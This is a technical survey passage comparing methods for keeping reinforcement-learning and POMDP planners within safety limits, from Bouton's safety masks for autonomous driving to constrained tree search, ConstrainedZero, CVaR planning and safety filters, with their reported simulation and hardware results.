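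*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a failure limit of 0.2, in which either of two risky actions alone raises the total risk to 0.19, but taking both raises it to 0.271. The paper also proves that no shield can both enforce such a limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose an agent reaches one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. With a limit of 0.5, a policy may choose the fatal action in one state but not in both. The shield has information only about the state the agent reached, so it cannot determine which action the policy would have chosen in the other. The paper's shields therefore take the history into account and guarantee the limit, but they block some safe policies.

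Another repair makes the remaining risk part of the state. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give the agent a risk allowance at the start. With each action, the agent assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these allowances may not exceed the current allowance, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk. They proved that the overall limit then holds during and after training. In the waiting example, the car would start with an allowance of 0.0001, use half of that starting amount on each wait, and have to go after the second. The agent also commits in advance to how much risk it will take in each possible next state, information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack.

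This proof still requires the true transition probabilities, which nobody has for human drivers. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces them with a set of possible values estimated from samples and guarantees that the safety limit holds even for the worst case in the set.

### From one pedestrian to a crowd

A grid that covered every road user at a busy intersection would be far too large for value iteration. Bouton had already worked on this problem with utility decomposition, which solves the task of avoiding a single road user and then combines the values for everyone present. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of combining them. One adds the values, and the other takes the minimum, so that the road user most at risk decides. Both ignore how the road users jointly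 limit what the car can do, so the researchers trained a further network δ to correct the result:

Q(s, a) ≈ minᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) + δ(s, a)

The test was a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, partly hidden behind an obstacle. Among policies with no collisions in 1,000 runs, the fastest that used the minimum took 9.65 s on average, and the correction cut this to 8.38 s. With the sum, the correction cut the time from 10.06 s to 9.84 s. A network trained directly on the whole problem, with the same budget of one million training samples as the other methods, took 10.70 s. These were the best policies from a search over training settings, so some may have avoided collisions by luck. Training δ is also not guaranteed to converge, and Bouton and colleagues warn that it could make the policy worse during training.

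*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) combined decomposition with the mask. Its basic problem has one car and one pedestrian besides the ego vehicle, so it can represent a car yielding to someone on a crosswalk. This time the checker solved the problem for the car and pedestrian together. Multiplying the state counts from the first study gives 204 × 793 × 145, or about 23 million states, which parallel computing could handle before the drive.

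On the road, the planner evaluates P and Q for every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one fixed obstacle, then takes the lowest value of each. It also adds one absent car and one absent pedestrian, in case either is about to appear from a hidden area. When making a decision every 0.1 s, the program could not keep up in real time with more than seven cars and one pedestrian. The researchers suggest deciding less often, down to once every 0.5 s, or evaluating the combinations in parallel.

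Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the minimum could make the car too cautious in a crowd. It can also make the safety check too lenient. If ten cars each pose an independent collision risk of 0.00005, the minimum probability of avoiding any one car is 0.99995, so the action passes a threshold of 0.9999. But the probability of avoiding all ten is only about 0.9995, which is below the threshold.

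### Five networks as a belief

The first study assumed that the car's sensors detected everything. In the larger system, the sensors are noisy, sometimes miss a road user or report one that is not there, and are blocked by obstacles. The system forms its belief from the predictions of five recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier observations. Each network predicts the position, heading and speed of the car and the pedestrian, and the probability that each is present. The researchers trained the networks on different parts of a set of 3,000 simulated trajectories, so their predictions differ when the observations are ambiguous. The five predictions are used like the particles in a particle filter.

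In one example, the ego vehicle waits at the stop line while a car passes behind an obstacle. The predicted probability of a hidden car rises over time because the networks learned that new cars keep arriving. An ordinary particle filter could also have estimated this probability, since the simulator's model was known, but the study did not compare the networks with one. The researchers hoped that networks could learn what is hard to model by hand, such as how often cars emerge from a particular side street.

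To apply the mask, the planner averages P(s, a) over the belief, as QMDP does with values. QMDP ignores the value of gathering information, but Bouton and colleagues argue that this does little harm here, since a car sees more anyway as it moves forward. That is reasonable for efficiency, but the approximation makes actions look safer than they are, because P(s, a) is calculated as if the car will see everything from the next step on. The mask may therefore allow an action that is safe only if the car sees a hidden vehicle sooner than it really would.

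The researchers tested the system in five scenarios:

- one other car, with sensor noise
- the same car, initially hidden behind an obstacle
- a car that yields to a pedestrian, with perfect sensing
- a car that yields if the ego vehicle enters the intersection first, also with perfect sensing
- a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, with noise and obstacles

Over 10,000 simulations, neither the masked learner nor a set of hand-written rules with the same mask had a collision. In the first four scenarios, the policies took broadly similar times, though the learner without the mask was the fastest and least safe in the two with perfect sensing. In the fifth, which had heavy traffic, the learned policies were about twice as fast as the rules, and the mask slowed the learner only slightly. The mask again provided the safety, and learning was worthwhile only in heavy traffic.

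The simulated road users followed the same model that the checker used, so these tests did not include the kind of mismatch that Bouton had blamed for the left-turn collisions in the T-junction study.

### Checking a belief instead of a state

In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) calculated the probability of success from the belief itself instead of using the QMDP shortcut. They converted the temporal-logic formula into an automaton, which tracks how much of the task the agent has completed, and added its state to the state of the POMDP. They then found the "success states", from which the agent can be certain of satisfying the formula. The agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching a success state and nothing otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

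This turns model checking into an ordinary POMDP problem. Bouton and colleagues solved it with SARSOP, an offline solver that concentrates on beliefs a good policy is likely to reach. SARSOP stores a set Γ of vectors, each with one number per state, and approximates the value of a belief as

U(b) = max over α in Γ of Σₛ α(s) b(s)

SARSOP also returns upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability of success. The lower bound is useful for safety because the computed policy should do at least that well if the model is right. QMDP gives only an upper bound. In 10,000 simulations of a robot on a slippery grid, the success rate settled near SARSOP's lower bound of about 0.90.

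In the largest test, which had 12,545 states, a rover had to collect a good rock and leave without picking up a bad one. It could only judge the rocks with a sensor that became less reliable with distance. In 87 s, the solver found a policy with a success probability of at least 0.979, within 0.0009 of the best possible. A drone problem with only 2,402 states was much harder because the drone had to track an agent that could be almost anywhere outside its view. The solver ran out of memory after three and a half hours, with a gap of 0.019 between its lower and upper bounds on the success probability.

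In another test, on the slippery grid, each move goes astray with probability 0.3. The risk accumulates over time, so under any policy the robot will eventually slip into cell C and break the rule "never enter cell C".

The method is still far from usable in the intersection system, and the paper contains no driving experiments. The method requires discrete states, and the driving grid has nearly 2,000 times as many as the largest problem in the paper. The precision is also too low, since a gap of 0.0009 is nine times the total risk of 0.0001 that λ = 0.9999 allows.

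### Merging where the gaps are small

In the lab's work on dense traffic, the learned policies had no such checker. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, studied a car merging from a ramp into slow traffic with gaps that could be under 2 m. Each driver on the main road has a hidden cooperation level c between 0 and 1, and makes room if the merging car will reach the merge point in less than c times the time the driver needs to get there. A driver with c = 0.5 yields only if the merging car needs less than half as long as the driver does. The merging car estimates how likely each driver is to cooperate from the driver's motion, and feeds these probabilities to the learned policy.

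In 1,000 simulations, this reduced collisions from 2% to about 0.6%, as low as the rate for a network that knew the true levels. A tree search with the true levels and an exact model had no collisions, but it often ran out of time before merging. The researchers wrote that the learned policies would need an additional safety mechanism before deployment.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) trained each new policy in traffic made up partly of earlier learned policies, so that it met a wider range of behavior. The merging policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but their collision rate stayed above 2%. A fixed formula kept the car from running into the vehicle ahead. The researchers put no safety rule on lane changes, because large gaps were so rare that requiring a minimum gap would have prevented the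 car from merging.

A strict probability threshold would cause a similar problem. If even the safest policy in such traffic succeeded only 99% of the time, no action at the start would meet a threshold of 0.9999. The car would have to follow the checker's safest policy until the risk had passed, and the learned policy would not affect the merge.

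## How can a planner obey an explicit safety limit, and has any of this run on real machines?

Bouton's mask limited the risk of each action but not the total risk of a drive. The lab's later planners include the limit in the problem they solve, so it applies to the whole plan.

### Penalty, budget or chance constraint

The simplest way to express safety is as a penalty. The planner maximises R(s, a) − λC(s, a), where C is a cost for unsafe behavior and λ is its weight. The designer has to guess a weight, run the planner, count the failures and try again. The T-junction study's penalty of 2,000 worked this way, and nobody could have predicted the collision rate from that number.

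A constrained POMDP keeps the cost separate from the reward and gives it a budget ĉ. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀, π ] ≤ ĉ

where b₀ is the starting belief. The designer chooses what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable on average. Leaving out discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows a cost of 1 in one run out of ten, or a cost of 10 in one run out of a hundred. Discounting weakens the limit further, since at γ = 0.95 a failure at step 20 counts as only 0.36 of a failure.

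A chance constraint limits the probability that a failure ever occurs:

P( failure at any step | b₀, π ) ≤ Δ

To set the limit, the designer lists the failures and states an acceptable probability, as aviation already does. The limit doesn't account for severity, so a scrape counts the same as a head-on crash.

### Dual ascent

Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, added cost budgets to POMCPOW and its relatives. Their method adjusts the weight λ during the search, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The search keeps two running averages for each action, the return Q and the cost Q_C, and favours actions with a high Q − λQ_C plus the usual exploration bonus. After each simulation it takes the action that currently looks best at the root and updates

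λ ← max(0, λ + α(Q_C(b, a) − ĉ))

where α is a step size. If the estimated cost is over budget, λ rises and costly actions become less attractive. If the cost is under budget, λ falls.

Suppose a risky action has a return of 20 and a cost of 0.3, a cautious one has a return of 15 and a cost of 0.05, and the budget is 0.1. The risky action scores higher while λ is below 20, and each time it does, λ rises by 0.2α. Above 20, the cautious action scores higher and λ falls by 0.05α. So λ stays around 20, and the risky action scores higher a fifth of the time. The best policy within the budget takes the risky action with that same probability, for an average cost of 0.1. This is why the planner may choose at random between actions that score almost equally.

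The researchers found that averaging the simulated costs made the planner too cautious, because the search has to try dangerous actions to learn about them, and their costs count against the safe action that came before. They added an option to send only the cost of the lowest-cost next action back up the tree. Like Bouton's mask, this option assumes that the safest action will follow.

Their version of Light Dark adds a cliff at position 12, with a cost of 1 for every step beyond it. The robot starts somewhere around position 2 and sees well only near 10, so a jump of 10 would take it over the cliff about half the time. With averaged costs, even a step of 1 had an estimated cost of 0.18, above the budget of 0.1. With the lowest-cost-action rule, steps of 1 and 5 both had an estimated cost of 0, and the search chose 5.

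The other two tests were Van der Pol Tag, with a budget for accurate looks at the target in place of the 5-point penalty, and a carbon storage problem in which an agent injects CO₂ underground and must not let any leak. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost:

| | Light Dark (budget 0.1) | Van der Pol Tag (budget 2.5) | Carbon storage (budget 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained POMCPOW | 17.1, 0.090 | 24.5, 1.57 | 3.93, 0.001 |
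| Constrained PFT-DPW | 51.9, 0.044 | −0.6, 1.05 | 4.19, 0.001 |
| Constrained POMCP-DPW | −6.5, 0.000 | 12.5, 1.71 | 3.17, 0.001 |

No solver was best in every test. In Light Dark, Jamgochian and colleagues compared constrained POMCPOW with ordinary POMCPOW run at several fixed penalties, and the constrained version earned more reward for its level of cost than the ordinary one did at any penalty. They acknowledge that the search satisfies the budget only in the limit of unlimited computing, and that progressive widening can miss high-cost branches.

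### One weight for every situation

A single λ guides the whole search, even though different situations call for different amounts of caution. Suppose the best plan begins with a cautious step that uses little of the budget, then takes a rewarding action that uses up the rest. A high λ steers the search away from the second action, while a low λ steers it towards options that exceed the budget, so neither value leads the search to spend much time on the best plan.

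Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, gave every node in the tree its own λ. A new node copies the value of its parent, then adjusts it according to the budget that remains at that point:

remaining budget = (budget before the step − expected cost of the step) / γ

Dividing the remainder by γ converts it to the next step's units. In Light Dark, this raised the share of simulations that tried the step of 5 from 49% to 63%, and the probability that the planner chose that step from 0.65 to 0.82.

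The share of Light Dark runs that went over budget fell from 10% to 2%, with little change in reward. In a small problem where the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, it fell from 59% to 27%. Carbon storage did not improve, with 8 of 10 runs over budget before the change and 9 of 10 after it. Stocco and colleagues explain that a single high λ is good enough when no cost is acceptable.

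The tiger result also shows that a planner can meet a budget on average cost even when most of its runs exceed that budget. The original planner's average cost was 0.66, within the budget of 0.9, but 59% of its runs went over. It also earned more reward than the new version (−4.8 against −16.2), so it was the better planner as the problem is defined. Stocco and colleagues prefer the new one based on how many runs exceed the budget, which the constraint does not limit. A designer who cares about that number should probably use a chance constraint.

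### Searching over ready-made controllers

Long tasks are hard for all of these planners because the search tree grows exponentially with depth. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) makes the tree shallower by searching over "options" instead of single actions. An option is a small controller for one part of the task, such as "turn, then drive until you hit a wall", with a rule for when to stop. If each decision has 4 choices with 5 possible outcomes each, a full tree over 12 single-action steps has 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, branches. With options that last 4 steps each, the same 12 steps take only 3 decisions, so the tree has 20³, or 8,000, branches.

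The COBeTS planner also uses dual ascent, but it can provide a stronger guarantee. Before each choice, it calculates how much of the budget remains. If every option keeps its expected cost within the amount it receives, the whole plan stays within budget no matter how early the search stops. Whoever writes the options is responsible for meeting that condition, since COBeTS does not make an unsafe controller safe.

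In Light Dark, COBeTS scored 68.6, against 5.9 for constrained PFT-DPW and −9.2 for constrained POMCPOW. In carbon storage it scored 3.40 and the other two about 1.5. In the two robot tasks, a simulated Roomba starts at an unknown position and must reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. One version senses only collisions with walls, and the other has a noisy laser that measures the distance ahead. COBeTS scored 5.73 and 5.23 on these, while the planners without options scored between −4.8 and −3.8 because they could not search far enough ahead to find the goal. COBeTS's average cost was within budget on all four tasks.

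The comparison favours COBeTS, since the researchers wrote its options for these tasks and gave the other planners no such help. The baseline scores also vary between papers. Constrained PFT-DPW scored 51.9 on Light Dark in the 2022 paper and 5.9 here, on what appears to be the same task. COBeTS still beats the higher score, but by much less.

### Learning the probability of failure

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses a chance constraint instead of a budget. It extends BetaZero, the lab's adaptation of the game-playing program AlphaZero to POMDPs. BetaZero trains a neural network on the results of its own tree searches. The network takes a summary of the belief, usually the mean and spread of each variable, and returns an estimate of the belief's value and a probability for each action. ConstrainedZero adds a third output, the probability of failure.

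Training alternates between simulating episodes and retraining the network. The planner first runs many simulated episodes, choosing each action by tree search with the current network. It labels every belief along the way with the search's action probabilities, the return that followed, and a 1 or 0 for whether a failure followed. It then retrains the network on these labels. The finished planner still searches before each action, but when the search reaches a new belief, it uses the network's estimates instead of running a rollout.

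The search passes failure probabilities back up the tree much as it does rewards. If p is the probability of failing now and p′ the probability of failing later, the combined figure is

p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ can reduce the weight of later failures. With δ = 1, a risk of 0.01 now and 0.05 later gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595. The formula assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful when a single hidden fact causes both. If there is a 5% chance that the other driver will hit the car whatever it does, the true risk over two steps is 5%, but the formula gives 9.75%. In such cases the error is on the safe side.

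Each action's failure estimate F(b, a) is an average over the simulations that tried it, unlike the figure from Bouton's checker. The network also learns from what actually happened, so F should be closer than the checker's figure to the risk of the policy in use.

### A limit that moves

If a planner allows only actions whose failure estimate F(b, a) is at most the designer's limit Δ₀, it may have no action to choose. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief in the tree its own threshold, which starts at Δ₀ and changes whenever the search updates a failure estimate. If the estimate is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. The search also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions it has tried, so at least one action always qualifies.

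The planner then applies the larger of Δ₀ and the adapted threshold, so adaptation can loosen the designer's limit but never tighten it. For example, a planner with a 1% limit will take an action with an estimated risk of 3% if that is the safest action available.

The planner sometimes has to loosen the threshold, since a car in a bad position still has to do something. This need not break the overall limit. If one run in ten reaches a belief with a 3% risk, that adds only 0.3 percentage points to the total risk. But the planner does not track how much of the limit earlier steps have used. Adaptive conformal inference, the method behind the threshold, has a convergence proof, but it covers how often estimates exceed the threshold, not how often the agent fails. Δ₀ is therefore better understood as a target than a guarantee, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may cause deviations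 from it.

They tested the planner on three simulated problems. In this version of Light Dark, stopping anywhere except near 0 is a failure. In the second, based on ACAS X, an aircraft adjusts its climb or descent to avoid passing within 50 m of another, with small penalties for alerts and reversals. The third is carbon storage, where any leak is a failure. Each cell gives the failure rate over 100 runs, then the average return:

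| | Light Dark (limit 1%) | Aircraft (limit 1%) | Carbon storage (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network without the search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |

ConstrainedZero matched its target each time, although 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% limit. The last row is nearly as good as the first, so most of the benefit was already in the trained network.

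The fixed threshold failed surprisingly often, given that it sounds stricter. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed constraint ignores the outcomes of the agent's actions, but there may be a simpler reason. As they describe the calculation, any action over the limit scores zero, so when every action is over the limit, the choice among them is arbitrary. Bouton's mask took the safest action in that situation. The experiment did not test a fixed threshold with such a fallback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement requires adaptation.

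On Light Dark, the researchers also compared ConstrainedZero with versions of BetaZero that used failure penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero combined safety and return better than any of these versions, and it needed only one setting, the safety limit.

### When an average hides the danger

Planners that use expected penalties average over the belief, and the average can be low even when a few of the possible states are disastrous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hidden car is in the way, in which case going would incur a penalty of 100, while waiting always incurs a penalty of 6. Going has an expected penalty of only 5, so the planner chooses to go.

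Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, replace the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.1, the hidden car is present in half of the worst tenth of cases, so going now has a cost of 50 and the planner waits. Only the cost calculation changes, and existing solvers such as POMCPOW can use it without modification. A chance constraint would also count the hidden car, as a 5% risk of failure, but CVaR accounts for how bad the failure is.

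Over 500 simulated runs per task, the change to POMCPOW cut obstacle hits in a version of Light Dark from 2.28 to 0.45 per run. In a pursuit task, time in danger zones fell from 4.03 steps to 0.04. Much of the danger in these tests came from random penalties, so the results only partly reflect how the method handles hidden states. In a task that required pushing an object past an obstacle, collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66, but the added caution also cut the share of runs that reached the goal from 64% to 33%. The method limits risk one step at a time, and Pariente and Indelman note that it may underestimate risk that builds up over a run.

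Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, a study from KTH in Stockholm, object to putting everything into one tree search. Such a search has to use the same time step for safety, which needs fast reactions, and for gathering information, which needs planning far ahead. They split the work among three controllers. The first heads for the goal as if the average of the belief were the true position. The second, which is learned, changes that command just enough to keep reducing the uncertainty. The third, a safety filter, makes the smallest further change that keeps a chosen share of the particles, such as 99%, out of the forbidden area. At that setting, the filter can't leave 5% of the particles in the forbidden area, but it can leave less than 1% there.

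In 100 runs of another Light Dark variant, this system reached the goal safely 99% of the time, compared with 35% to 56% for the lab's constrained POMCPOW and constrained PFT-DPW. When a robot had to locate itself by its distance from an antenna, this system succeeded 95% of the time and the lab's planners 0%. The lab's planners were at a disadvantage because they solve problems with expected costs, so Vahs and colleagues had to translate the task into that form. Vahs and colleagues did not test ConstrainedZero, which would have been a closer match.

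The filter's safety guarantee covers only the interval between two measurements. Over M intervals, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to (1 − δ)^M, where δ is the risk allowed in each interval. At 99% per interval and five measurements a second, that probability is only about 60% over ten seconds of movement. In both simulations, at least 98% of runs were safe.

### What has run on physical machines

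The lab's results at T-junctions, on freeways, at intersections and in dense merging traffic all came from simulators, as did its tests of constrained planners. These papers report no vehicle trials, though the lab or its industrial partners may have run some separately. Moss and colleagues describe ACAS X as a real-world application of POMDPs, but their own aircraft test was a simplified simulation.

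Vahs and colleagues ran their controllers on hardware, a platform that floats on air bearings above a smooth floor to imitate weightlessness. The robot's position was unknown, and it had to locate itself by bumping into walls. The information-gathering controller, trained only in simulation, ran 10 times a second and the safety filter 50 times a second, with 8,000 particles. In one run the platform bumped the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped a wall again to confirm its position before finishing. The robot estimated its speed using an external motion-capture system with added noise. The paper describes individual runs and does not give a success rate.

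An older driving example comes from the National University of Singapore. In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (2015), Bai, Cai and colleagues drove a converted golf cart across a busy campus plaza of about 70 m by 60 m. The hidden variable was each pedestrian's intention, either to reach a destination such as a bus stop or shop entrance, or to stand still. A separate program planned the path, and the POMDP solver DESPOT chose three times a second whether to speed up, hold speed or slow down, accounting for the six nearest pedestrians.

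In one test, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. Standing still became the pedestrian's most probable intention, but the cart kept slowing until this became more certain, then accelerated past. In another test, the cart drove through a crowd of almost 30 people. The planner had no explicit safety limit and relied instead on a large penalty for getting too close, a top speed of 1.5 m/s, and an emergency brake that acted whenever someone came within 0.5 m.

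Bai and colleagues could not repeat the same crowd for a second controller, so they compared the two in simulation, using recorded pedestrian movements that could not react to the cart. Over more than 10,000 trials, the planner had a near-miss rate of 0.43% and finished in 38.6 s, compared with 1.92% and 48.4 s for a simple rule based on the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The plaza tests showed that a POMDP planner could keep up with a real crowd at walking pace, but Bai and colleagues did not report a failure rate.
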